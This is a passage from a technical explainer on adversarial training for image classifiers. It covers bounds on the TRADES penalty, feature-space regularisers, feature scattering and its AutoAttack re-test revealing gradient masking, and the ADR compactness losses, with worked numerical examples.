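which is the variance of $d_i$ when class $i$ has probability $p_i$.

A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the range of $d$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|d\|$, so the curvature never exceeds $\|d\|^2/2$. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that no constant below 1/2 would work for all $p$. The error of a straight-line estimate is at most half the largest curvature along the way, which gives

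$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \;\le\; \tfrac14\,\|W(f'-f)\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14\,\|W\|^2\,\|f'-f\|^2$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, proves the first inequality for the attention layers of language models, which use the same softmax. The paper also bounds the divergence by $\sqrt{2}\,\|d\|$, which is the better bound once $\|d\|$ exceeds about 5.7.

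In the cat-and-dog example, the attack changes the logits from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 3 and 0. The squared length of the shift is 5, so the bound is 1.25, and the actual divergence is 0.82.

The bound holds for any last layer whose $\|W\|$ is limited, including one trained later on the same features. It weakens quickly if the features come from an earlier layer, because the Lipschitz constant of all the remaining layers then replaces $\|W\|$. In the earlier ten-layer example, with a total stretch of almost 58, this would multiply the bound by more than 3,000.

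### TRADES as a distance between features

If the logit shift is small, the probabilities and hence the curvature barely change along the way. The divergence is then about half the curvature at the clean image:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac12\,(f'-f)^\top W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W\,(f'-f)$$

Conangla Planes also shows how accurate this approximation is. If $R$ is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of $d$, the ratio of the divergence to the variance lies between $(R - 1 + e^{-R})/R^2$ and $(e^R - 1 - R)/R^2$. Both bounds approach 1/2 as $R$ approaches 0. For the cat picture, $R$ is 3 and the bounds are 0.23 and 1.79. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.49, while the true value is 0.82. For a shift a tenth as large, it gives 0.0049, while the true value is 0.0052.

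For small attacks, TRADES is a latent regulariser that penalises a squared distance in feature space, and the classifier determines how that distance is measured. A change in the features adds to the penalty only if it changes the differences between logits. With three classes and 64 features, those differences depend on at most two directions, so movement in the other 62 does not affect the penalty.

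The distance also depends on how uncertain the prediction is. With two classes, the variance is $p_1 p_2 (d_1 - d_2)^2$. The factor $p_1 p_2$ is 0.25 for a 50% prediction, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. The same small change in the logits therefore produces a distance about 25 times as large for an image classified with 50% confidence as for one classified with 99% confidence. The Fisher matrix that Wei and colleagues use to choose perturbations is this same matrix mapped back from the features to the pixels.

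### Close predictions don't require close features

The bound has no useful converse. Take two classes and two features, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (-1, 0)$. An image with features $(1.1, 0)$ has logits 1.1 and −1.1, and probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. Two possible shifts have very different effects:

| Feature shift | Latent distance | KL divergence | Probability of class 1 afterwards |
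|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 3)$ | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| $(-1.1, 0)$ | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The longer shift is harmless because the classifier does not use the second feature. The shorter shift moves the image to the decision boundary. Yet a squared Euclidean penalty is 9 for the longer shift and 1.21 for the shorter one.

When a prediction is confident, the features can move far without changing it much, even along directions the classifier uses. If the features move from $(5, 0)$ to $(10, 0)$, the latent distance is 5 but the divergence is only 0.0004, because the probability of class 1 was already above 99.99% at $(5, 0)$.

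In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove a partial converse for networks that give every class a probability of at least $\tau$. The squared logit distance is then at most $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. Their theorem compares two networks on the same images, but it also covers attacks, because the second network can be the first one with the attack applied to its input. With $\tau = 0.01$ the multiplier is about 8,500, so a divergence of 0.01 still allows a logit distance of 9.2. With ten classes, a distance of 6.4 is enough to move a 91% prediction from one class to another. Nielsen and colleagues find the bound too weak to be useful in practice. When they trained student networks to imitate a teacher, matching predictions by KL divergence preserved much less of the teacher's feature structure than matching logits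 did.

### How far the features can move

A latent distance does guarantee the label if it is small enough. The lead of class $y$ over class $j$ is $z_y - z_j$, and the attack changes it by $(w_y - w_j)^\top(f'-f)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most $\|w_y - w_j\|\,\|f'-f\|$. The network therefore keeps the label $y$ whenever

$$\|f'-f\| \;<\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|}$$

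The right side is the distance from the clean features to the nearest decision boundary in feature space. In the two-feature example it is $2.2/2 = 1.1$, which equals the length of the dangerous shift. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the shift of length 3 is harmless. Pinsker's inequality gives the corresponding condition for predictions. In this example, no attack with a divergence below 0.32 can change the label.

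A latent penalty reduces the left side of the inequality above but doesn't raise the right side. It also acts only on the attacks found during training, so a small penalty doesn't prove that the inequality holds for every perturbation in the budget.

### Shrinking and collapsing features

Training can reduce a Euclidean penalty without making the network more robust, by shrinking the features and enlarging the last layer's weights to match. If the features in the two-feature example shrink to a tenth of their size, the length of the dangerous shift falls from 1.1 to 0.11, and the squared penalty falls from 1.21 to 0.0121. But the distance to the decision boundary also falls to 0.11, so the attack still reaches it.

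Such rescaling is a special case of a theorem that Nielsen and colleagues build on. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the features $f$ to $Af$ and its inverse transpose transforms the class weights, the logits don't change. Training can therefore shrink the features along some directions and not others. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

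A common remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before comparing them. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) uses the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Rescaling all the features does not change this distance.

However, normalising removes only the overall scale. Suppose an attack moves the features from $(1.1, 0)$ to $(-1.1, 0)$, which turns a 90% prediction into a 10% one. The vectors point in opposite directions, so the cosine distance is 2, its maximum. If the second feature were 10 for every image, the predictions would be the same, but the cosine distance would be only 0.024.

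A more drastic way to lower the penalty is collapse, where the network gives every image the same features. Any distance between clean and attacked features is then zero, whether or not the features are normalised. The TRADES penalty is also zero, because the network makes the same prediction for every image. The label loss prevents collapse. With ten equally common classes, a constant prediction has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 10$, or about 2.3, and the network can only improve on that by giving different classes different features.

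The label loss doesn't prevent a partial collapse, in which attacked features stay close to clean ones but the classes also move closer together. Waseda and colleagues saw signs of this on CIFAR-10 when they trained a ResNet-18 with a label loss on both clean and attacked images and a plain cosine penalty on the features. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked features reached 0.9985, compared with 0.9693 for TRADES, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.50%, compared with 48.54% for TRADES. Plots of the features also showed relatively poorly separated classes.

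### The KL divergence as a squared error

The link between TRADES and squared distances becomes exact when it concerns gradients. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that the KL divergence gives the same training updates as the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy:

$$\tfrac14 \sum_{j,k} p_j p_k\,(d_j - d_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_j p_j \log p'_j$$

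An operation called stop-gradient treats some quantities as constants during training. In the squared error, the weights $p_j p_k$ and the attacked logits are constants, so the gradient flows only through the clean logits. In the cross-entropy, the clean probabilities $p_j$ are constants, so the gradient flows only through the attacked logits.

The double sum is twice the variance of $d$, so the first term equals the second-order approximation of the divergence. The approximation is accurate only for small shifts, but the gradients agree for shifts of any size. The two losses still differ in value. For the cat picture, the terms add up to $0.49 + 1.26 = 1.75$, while the divergence is 0.82.

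To check the gradients, differentiate the identity for the divergence given earlier. With $\bar d = \sum_k p_k d_k$, the results are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(d_i - \bar d), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_i} = p'_i - p_i$$

For the dangerous shift in the two-feature example, the penalty's gradient with respect to the first logit is 0.20 on the clean image and −0.40 on the attacked one. Gradient descent on the penalty raises the attacked logit and lowers the clean one, making the clean prediction less confident. The label loss pushes the clean logit up, but its gradient is only −0.10, so at the usual TRADES weight of $\beta = 6$ the penalty's push is about 12 times as strong. The network uses the same weights for both images, so the stronger push on the attacked logit can still raise the clean one indirectly. Even so, the calculation shows one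 way TRADES can lower clean accuracy.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, use the decomposition to change the penalty. They let the squared error move the attacked logits too. They also flatten the weights by raising $p_j p_k$ to a power $\gamma$ below one, and replace each image's probabilities in the weights with the average for its true class. An incorrect prediction on a difficult image then can't distort the weights for that image. They added these changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, starting from a strengthened version of TRADES:

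| Penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Squared error also moves attacked logits | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| Flatter weights, $\gamma = 0.4$ | 64.15 | 31.70 |
| Class-average weights, $\gamma = 0.4$ | 65.76 | 31.91 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the weights, which determine how much each logit difference counts. At $\gamma = 0$ all the weights would be equal and the term would be a plain squared distance between logits, much like the penalty in adversarial logit pairing. Lowering $\gamma$ helped only up to a point. With class-average weights, reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 raised clean accuracy to 66.69% but lowered robust accuracy to 31.23%. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million synthetic images, replacing the KL penalty raised robust accuracy by just 0.44 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.28 points.

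### The choices that define a method

Methods in this field differ in five ways: the layer they penalise, the distance they use, what they compare, what the training attack maximises, and which side of the penalty receives gradients. TRADES, logit pairing and AR-AT (Waseda and colleagues' final method) all compare an image with its own attacked copy but differ in the other four ways.

| Method | Layer | Distance | Attack maximises | Gradients go to |
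|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Class probabilities | KL divergence | The same divergence | Both images |
| Logit pairing | Logits | Euclidean | Label loss | Both images |
| AR-AT | Late features | Cosine | Label loss | Attacked image |

Waseda and colleagues found that the choice of layers made little difference as long as it included late ones. Across four choices in a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD ranged from 51.78% to 52.27%, and clean accuracy from 86.28% to 87.93%.

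The choice of distance determines how heavily each shift is penalised, and so does the order of its arguments if the distance isn't symmetric. Zhang and colleagues note that the clean and attacked predictions can swap places in the TRADES penalty. For small shifts, the swap leaves the penalty almost unchanged because both versions have the same second-order approximation. For the dangerous shift in the two-feature example, it raises the divergence from 0.37 to 0.51.

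A method can also compare the attacked image with something other than its clean copy. LBGAT (2021) matches the attacked image's logits to a second network's logits for the clean image. Other methods compare images of the same class, or whole batches of features.

The choice of attack matters because a penalty can only act on the perturbations that the attack produces during training. Suppose the pixel budget allows either shift in the two-feature example. An attack that maximises the KL divergence will produce the dangerous shift, but one that maximises Euclidean feature distance will produce the harmless shift, so the network will never train on the dangerous one.

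A squared Euclidean penalty pulls the clean and attacked features towards each other with equal force. Adding a stop-gradient on the clean side makes the penalty pull only the attacked features towards the clean ones.

Two of Waseda and colleagues' experiments come close to a direct comparison of feature and prediction penalties. Both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, passed the penalty's gradients only through the attacked images, and normalised clean and attacked images separately. With a cosine penalty on the last layer's features, the network reached 85.51% clean accuracy and 49.30% under AutoAttack. With a KL penalty on the predictions, it reached 85.62% and 48.58%. The 0.7-point difference in robust accuracy is not much larger than the 0.47-point standard deviation they report across five runs of their method, AR-AT. They argue that feature penalties can do better because earlier layers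 contain more varied information than logits. They cite the full AR-AT, which reached 87.82% and 49.02%, but it also penalises several layers and adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones.

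## Feature scattering: attacks that spread a batch apart in feature space

The training losses of TRADES, logit pairing and AR-AT all include a distance between clean and attacked images. Zhang and Wang's feature scattering uses such a distance only to choose the perturbations. It perturbs a whole batch of images so that their features move away from those of the clean batch, then trains the network to label the perturbed images correctly.

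### Why attack without labels?

The attack in standard adversarial training follows the gradient of the label loss, so every perturbation depends on the correct label. With a single large step, this can cause label leaking, where the network is typically more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones. The network has then learned little about resisting attacks with different perturbations.

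More attack steps reduce the leak but slow training. Another remedy is to aim each attack at a particular wrong class. Zhang and Wang consider this only a partial solution, and the perturbation still reveals one class the image doesn't belong to. An attack that never uses the label avoids the problem.

They also object that label-based attacks push every image towards the decision boundary without accounting for how the images lie relative to one another. Natural images occupy a small, structured part of the space of possible pixel values. In their account, label-based perturbations tilt or shrink that structure, so the network trains on a distorted version of the data. A two-dimensional illustration shows label-based perturbations crowding towards the boundary while scattered points spread out in more directions. They offer this argument as motivation and don't prove it.

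### The distance between two batches

To measure how far a perturbed batch has moved, feature scattering uses optimal transport. Suppose each of $n$ clean images holds $1/n$ of some material, and each of the $n$ perturbed images must receive $1/n$. Moving one unit from clean image $i$ to perturbed image $j$ costs $C_{ij}$. A plan $T$ specifies the amount $T_{ij}$ moved between each pair, and the transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

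$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \sum_i T_{ij} = \tfrac1n$$

Zhang and Wang prefer the transport distance to a KL divergence between the two sets of features. Two finite sets usually share no points, and then the KL divergence gives no useful gradient, while the transport distance still changes gradually as the points move.

The cost $C_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the features of clean image $i$ and those of perturbed image $j$. Here $f$ includes every layer before the softmax, so the "latent space" is the space of logits, which has only ten dimensions on CIFAR-10.

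Cosine distance on logits measures something different from the KL divergence in TRADES. If an attack doubles the logits $(2, 1)$ to $(4, 2)$, the probability of the first class rises from 73% to 88%, but the cosine distance is zero. If it adds 5 to both logits in $(5, 0)$, giving $(10, 5)$, the probabilities stay the same, but the cosine distance is 0.11.

### Transport with two images

A two-class network might give a cat picture the logits $(5, 0)$ and a dog picture $(0, 5)$. A transport plan for these two images matches the same share of each image's mass to its own perturbed copy and the rest to the other copy. The transport objective is linear in that share, so it always has a minimum at a share of 0 or 1. The transport distance is therefore the smaller of two averages, $(C_{11} + C_{22})/2$ for matching each image to its own copy and $(C_{12} + C_{21})/2$ for swapping them.

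If the attack moves the cat picture to $(4, 3)$ and the dog picture to $(3, 4)$, each image is at a cosine distance of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ from its own copy and $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ from the other image's copy. Matching each image to its own copy gives the smaller average distance, so the transport distance is 0.2. The table compares this attack with three others.

| Cat picture after attack | Dog picture after attack | Own-copy cost | Swapped cost | Transport distance | Labels |
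|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(4, 3)$ | $(3, 4)$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Both correct |
| $(3, 4)$ | $(4, 3)$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Both wrong |
| $(0, 5)$ | $(5, 0)$ | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Both wrong |
| $(3, -4)$ | $(-4, 3)$ | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Both correct |

In the second row, the attack fools the network on both images, but the transport distance is no larger than in the first. In the third row, the two images have swapped places. Every prediction is wrong, but the distance is zero because the two batches contain the same set of features. The last row has the largest distance, and there the images have moved away from each other but kept their labels.

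Making one image resemble another clean image in the batch therefore adds little to the transport distance, even though it is often the most useful move for an attacker who wants a wrong label. In a real network, a small change in pixels can produce only some of these moves, but the example shows that scattering a batch and fooling a classifier are different goals.

### The Sinkhorn solver

For larger batches, finding the exact plan means solving a linear programme, which would be slow to repeat at every training step. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves an easier problem. As the code in *bregman pytorch* states it, the algorithm minimises

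$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij} C_{ij} + r \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \log T_{ij}$$

under the same constraints on $T$. The added term favours plans that spread the material out, and $r$ sets how strongly. The algorithm starts from a table with entries $e^{-C_{ij}/r}$. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to $1/n$.

With $r = 0.2$, the first attack in the table above gives starting entries of $e^{-1} = 0.368$ on the diagonal and $e^{-2} = 0.135$ off it. Each row sums to 0.503, and rescaling the rows to sum to 0.5 changes the entries to 0.366 and 0.134. The columns then also sum to 0.5, so the algorithm stops. About 73% of the material stays with its own image, and the cost is 0.25, compared with the exact cost of 0.2.

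Zhang and Wang set $r$ to 0.01. In the same example, this makes the diagonal entries $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times as large as the others, so the plan is practically exact. Material spreads only between images whose costs differ by around 0.01. Images with such similar logits usually belong to the same class, so the attack tends to push an image away from a group of similar clean images as well as from its own clean copy.

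Such a small $r$ can cause numerical problems. The maximum cosine distance, 2, gives a starting entry of $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PythonOT's *Source code for ot.bregman* recommends a stabilised solver for small values of $r$. Zhang and Wang also tried a different solver, the inexact proximal point method. It gave 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 70.5% for Sinkhorn.

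### The training loop

For each batch, feature scattering does the following:

1. It moves every colour value by a random amount within the budget of 8 levels.
2. It computes the transport plan between the clean and perturbed logits. Holding the plan fixed, it finds the gradient of the distance with respect to the perturbed pixels.
3. It moves every colour value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, then projects the result back into the budget.
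4. It updates the weights once to lower the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed images.

The random start serves the same purpose as the noise in TRADES. It also varies the size of the perturbations. After a step up, a value that started 3 levels up ends at the limit of 8, while one that started 3 levels down ends at 5. About half the values end at the limit, and the average change is about 6 levels.

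*attack_methods.py*, in the code released with the paper, runs the attack on a copy of the network, so the transport distance can't change the weights directly. Only the label loss trains them.

Zhang and Wang use one attack step, so each batch takes much less computation than in their version of standard adversarial training, which uses seven. However, they train for 200 epochs instead of 100. They also use unusually strong label smoothing. Their smoothing of 0.5 lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to about 0.5 and divides the rest among the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correct logit should therefore exceed each of the others by only a little over 2.

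The method depends heavily on label smoothing. Without it, accuracy under PGD fell to 35.3%, below the 44.8% of standard adversarial training. A smoothing of 0.5 raised accuracy to 68.4%, while standard adversarial training reached at most 47.4% with smoothing. The proposed explanation is that scattered features should go with similarly diffuse labels. Accuracy also rose with batch size, from 58.7% for batches of 40 images to 68.4% for batches of 60.

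### How it relates to TRADES

Both methods search for perturbations without using labels, but they then train on different losses.

| Method | The attack maximises | Training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Label loss | Label loss on attacked images |
| TRADES | KL divergence for each image | Label loss on clean images plus $\beta$ times that divergence |
| Feature scattering | Transport distance for the batch | Label loss on attacked images |

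Feature scattering lacks the worst-case guarantee that standard adversarial training would have with a perfect attack, because its attack maximises a transport distance while its training minimises the loss. Even if the attack finds the largest possible transport distance, the network may have a low loss on the scattered images and a high loss on other images within the perturbation budget.

Zhang and Wang describe their method as equivalent to training on clean images with an added regulariser that depends on the whole batch, but they never write this regulariser in closed form. An earlier draft presented the idea as a theorem. NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper, but its decision note called the theorem meaningless. Any training loss equals the clean loss plus whatever is left over, so the claim is not specific to feature scattering. The note added that a negligible term involving the whole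 batch would make any regulariser "coupled" in this sense. The published paper makes the claim in prose rather than as a theorem.

The leftover does have an informative form for a single image. Let $q$ be the target probabilities, smoothed or not, and let $d$ again be the shift in the logits. The identity used earlier for the KL divergence gives

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p'_i = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') + \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,d_i$$

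The left side is the loss that feature scattering minimises. The right side is the sum of the clean label loss, the TRADES penalty with $\beta = 1$ and a term that depends on the label. Without label smoothing, these three terms are 0.14, 0.82 and 0.38 for the cat picture whose logits change from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 3 and 0, and they add up to the attacked loss of 1.35, apart from rounding.

When the clean prediction matches its target, the label term is zero and the gradient on the attacked logits is $p' - p$, the same as in TRADES with $\beta = 1$. No gradient pulls the clean logits towards the attacked ones, so the loss acts like a TRADES penalty with a stop-gradient on the clean side. When the prediction and target differ, the label term can be negative. The loss then does not penalise, or even rewards, a shift towards the correct class, which TRADES would penalise.

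The same identity holds for standard adversarial training, which uses the same loss on a given attacked image. Apart from settings such as label smoothing, the two methods differ only in how they choose perturbations, and other images in the batch affect the loss only through that choice.

### The original results

Zhang and Wang trained a WRN-28-10 and tested it with PGD on two losses, cross-entropy and CW (named after Carlini and Wagner). The CW loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The number after each attack's name is its number of steps. Bilateral training, an earlier method from the same researchers, perturbs both labels and images.

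| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | CW-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.7 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Bilateral training | 91.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

Feature scattering appeared to raise both robust accuracy under PGD-20, by 25.6 points, and clean accuracy, by 4.3 points. On CIFAR-100, it reached 73.9% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 59.9% and 22.6% for standard adversarial training.

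Some of the results were already reason for caution. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy after 100 steps was almost the same under the two losses. With feature scattering, it differed by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 16 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, which suggests that the 20-step attack had stopped well below the maximum loss.

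Each ablation changed one part of the method on CIFAR-10. The first two rows below replace scattering with random noise or a label-based attack. The other rows keep scattering but change how it matches the two batches.

| Source of the perturbation | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3 | 29.9 | 26.2 |
| Label-based attack | 86.9 | 56.0 | 50.3 |
| Scattering, each image matched to its own copy | 87.4 | 57.5 | 50.6 |
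| Scattering, each image matched equally to all copies | 90.0 | 57.1 | 51.4 |
| Scattering, optimal transport | 90.0 | 70.5 | 60.6 |

Removing the label from the attack made little difference by itself. With each image matched to its own copy, scattering beat the label-based attack by only 1.5 points under PGD-20. Matching by optimal transport instead added another 13 points. The label-based version shared feature scattering's other training settings and scored 11 points above ordinary adversarial training, so those settings raised the measured robustness even without scattering.

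### Black-box tests and the reviewers' doubts

Zhang and Wang tested their network against black-box attacks, which do not use the target network's gradients, by making adversarial examples on other networks. Accuracy under 100-step CW was 88.8% when the examples came from an undefended network and 79.8% when they came from a second network trained by feature scattering. Both figures are well above the 60.6% under direct attack. Zhang and Wang took this as evidence against gradient masking, since examples from another network would tend to work better than direct attacks if the network's own gradients were misleading.

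The submitted draft showed almost no such difference. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2019) noticed that adversarial examples made on an undefended network seemed to work slightly better than direct attacks, and suspected gradient masking. The figures for those examples were actually direct-attack results entered by mistake. After the correction, one reviewer raised the paper's score from 5 to 7.

One reviewer also thought the gradient-free attack in the reply was weak and asked for more. Another objected that the tests ran the attack five times with random restarts and reported the lowest accuracy of any run. This overstates robustness, because different runs may fool different images. If two runs each fool a different tenth of the images, accuracy is 90% in each run but only 80% against an attacker who can try both. The reviewers also pressed for the release of the trained network so that others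 could check the results.

### The AutoAttack re-test

Croce and Hein tested the released network with AutoAttack in 2020, which reduced its accuracy to 36.64%. The original paper reported 60.6%, and standard adversarial training reached 44.04%. The next table gives the result of each AutoAttack component. The other two networks are slightly deeper, and the TRADES test used a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255.

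| Attack | Feature scattering (%) | Standard adversarial training (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 64.42 | 44.75 | 55.28 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, targeted logit ratio | 37.29 | 44.28 | 53.10 |
| FAB, smallest change that flips the label | 38.48 | 44.75 | 53.45 |
| Square, gradient-free | 59.12 | 53.10 | 59.43 |
| All four combined | 36.64 | 44.04 | 53.08 |

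The logit-ratio loss divides the gap between two logits by another difference between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. Replacing cross-entropy with the targeted version of this loss lowered accuracy by 27 points for feature scattering and by half a point for standard adversarial training. The cross-entropy gradient evidently leads the attack away from adversarial examples that exist within the budget. The gradient-free Square attack also beat cross-entropy PGD on feature scattering, although it was weaker than PGD on the other two networks.

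Much of the drop came from targeting specific wrong classes. An untargeted version of the logit-ratio attack, with five random restarts, left accuracy at 48.96%. The targeted version tried nine wrong classes in turn and reduced it to 37.29%. For standard adversarial training, switching from the untargeted to the targeted attack changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

Step size also mattered. Using cross-entropy PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, Croce and Hein measured 67.38% robust accuracy for feature scattering when the step was a tenth of the budget, and 57.31% when it was twice the budget. On most other networks, such large steps made the attack weaker. Croce and Hein suggest that defences of this kind distort the loss so much that a near-random search beats careful gradient ascent. Two networks trained by bilateral training also fell sharply, to 29.35% and 26.93%, and neither of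 the methods that had beaten standard adversarial training in the 2019 comparison kept its lead.

A separate test in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gave a similar result. Of the eleven published defences tested, only two showed signs of gradient masking, and feature scattering was one of them. Its accuracy was 71.5% under FGSM and 39.0% under AutoAttack. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered its FGSM accuracy by only half a point, while a robust network trained with extra unlabelled data lost 17.5 points. Feature scattering's accuracy was still 67.0% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. The extra gradient-free tests that the reviewers requested might therefore also have missed the problem, depending on the attack.

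On the method's project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) attribute the robustness to "model improvement instead of gradient masking", citing the direct and black-box attacks. They don't mention AutoAttack there or in the instructions they published with the code, which link to a trained CIFAR-10 network.

### What remains of the ablations

The re-test covered only the full method, so the ablation results still rest on FGSM, PGD and CW. Optimal transport's 10-point advantage over own-copy matching under CW-100 is much smaller than the further 24 points the full method lost under AutoAttack. Own-copy matching would come out ahead if it lost fewer than 14 points, but would remain behind if it lost as much as the full method. The original ranking may only show which version most hinders PGD's search, so it can't establish that comparing whole batches makes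 a network more robust. That matters for later methods such as ATLD, which builds on feature scattering.

The comparison with random noise holds up better. The network trained on random noise kept 18.3% accuracy under PGD-100, and a stronger attack could only lower that figure. The full method kept about twice as much under AutoAttack, so scattering provides some robustness. Its clean accuracy of 90% also stands. In the re-test, feature scattering had about 3 points more clean accuracy than standard adversarial training and 7 points less robust accuracy. A smaller $\beta$ in TRADES can give a similar trade-off.

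## Local and global compactness: the method of Bui et al.

The Adversary Divergence Reduction Network (ADR), which Bui and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020, differs from feature scattering by including distances between features in the training loss. One term pulls an attacked image's features towards those of its clean copy, and another groups the features of each class. Bui and colleagues claim in their abstract that ADR improves accuracy on both clean and attacked images. But ADR also includes the KL penalty from TRADES, so its results don't directly show what the feature terms contribute.

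### The training loss

For each clean image $x$, PGD finds one attacked copy $x_a$ by maximising either the label loss, as in standard adversarial training, or the KL divergence, as in TRADES. Bui and colleagues call the two versions ADR-ADV and ADR-TRADES. Neither attack directly maximises the change in the features, so the feature terms act only on the displacement caused by attacking the predictions.

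The network then minimises a sum of five losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_{\text{lc}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{lc}} + \lambda_{\text{gb}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{gb}} + \lambda_{\text{conf}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} + \lambda_{\text{smt}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{smt}}$$

The label loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to the cross-entropy on the attacked one. Local compactness is the distance between their features:

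$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x_a)\|_p$$

The definition allows the l1, Euclidean or l-infinity norm, and the published settings don't specify which one the experiments used. The distance isn't squared, so with the Euclidean norm the penalty pulls just as hard on features that are almost in place as on those that are far away.

Bui and colleagues worried that local compactness alone might let the features spread out across the space, lowering accuracy on clean and attacked images alike. They therefore added global compactness, which compares pairs of clean images within a batch:

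$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gb}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w_{ij}\,\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|_p\big], \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = y_j \\ (\alpha - 1)/\alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Bui et al. set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the weight for two images of different classes is about −0.01. Minimising the term pulls images of the same class together and, much more weakly, pushes images of different classes apart.

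The last two losses come from the clustering assumption, an idea from semi-supervised learning. It holds that a decision boundary should run through the gaps between clusters of data and never through a cluster. The confidence loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$ is the entropy of the clean prediction plus the entropy of the attacked one, and lowering it makes both predictions more confident. The smoothness loss keeps the two predictions close:

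$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smt}} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(x_a)\big)$$

where $h(x)$ here stands for the class probabilities.

The confidence loss doesn't use the label, so it also strengthens wrong predictions. After the attack on the cat picture from the earlier examples, the network gives dog a probability of 71%. Reducing the entropy of that prediction raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit. The label loss has the opposite effect and is stronger here. Its gradient on the cat logit is −0.74, compared with 0.16 for the entropy.

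In *Supplementary to "Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness"*, Bui et al. set each loss weight to 0 or 1. The weights for local compactness, global compactness and smoothness are 1 throughout, while the weight for the confidence loss is 1 only for the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks. Bui et al. concede that finer tuning could give better results.

### The compactness terms for three images

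Suppose a batch contains two cats and a dog, with two features per image:

| Image | Clean features | Attacked features | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | $(4, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | 1 |
| Cat B | $(4, 3)$ | $(4, 1)$ | 2 |
| Dog | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 3)$ | 3 |

With the Euclidean norm, local compactness is the average of the last column, which is 2. For global compactness, the clean cats are 3 apart, and the dog is 4 from cat A and 5 from cat B. The average over the three pairs is

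$$\frac{1 \times 3 \;-\; 0.0101 \times (4 + 5)}{3} \approx 0.97$$

Bringing the cats one unit closer together, with their distances to the dog unchanged, would lower this term by 0.33. Moving the dog one unit further from both cats would lower it by 0.007, about a fiftieth as much.

In a dataset with ten equally common classes, a random pair is nine times as likely to come from different classes as from the same one, but the combined weight of the pull is still 11 times that of the push. Shrinking all the features therefore lowers the global term unless the average distance between classes is more than 11 times the average distance within a class. In the three-image batch, halving every feature halves both compactness terms, to 1 and 0.48, and the next layer can cancel the change. When the ratio of the average distances exceeds 11, the global term is negative and enlarging all the features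 lowers it further, but the local term counteracts this growth.

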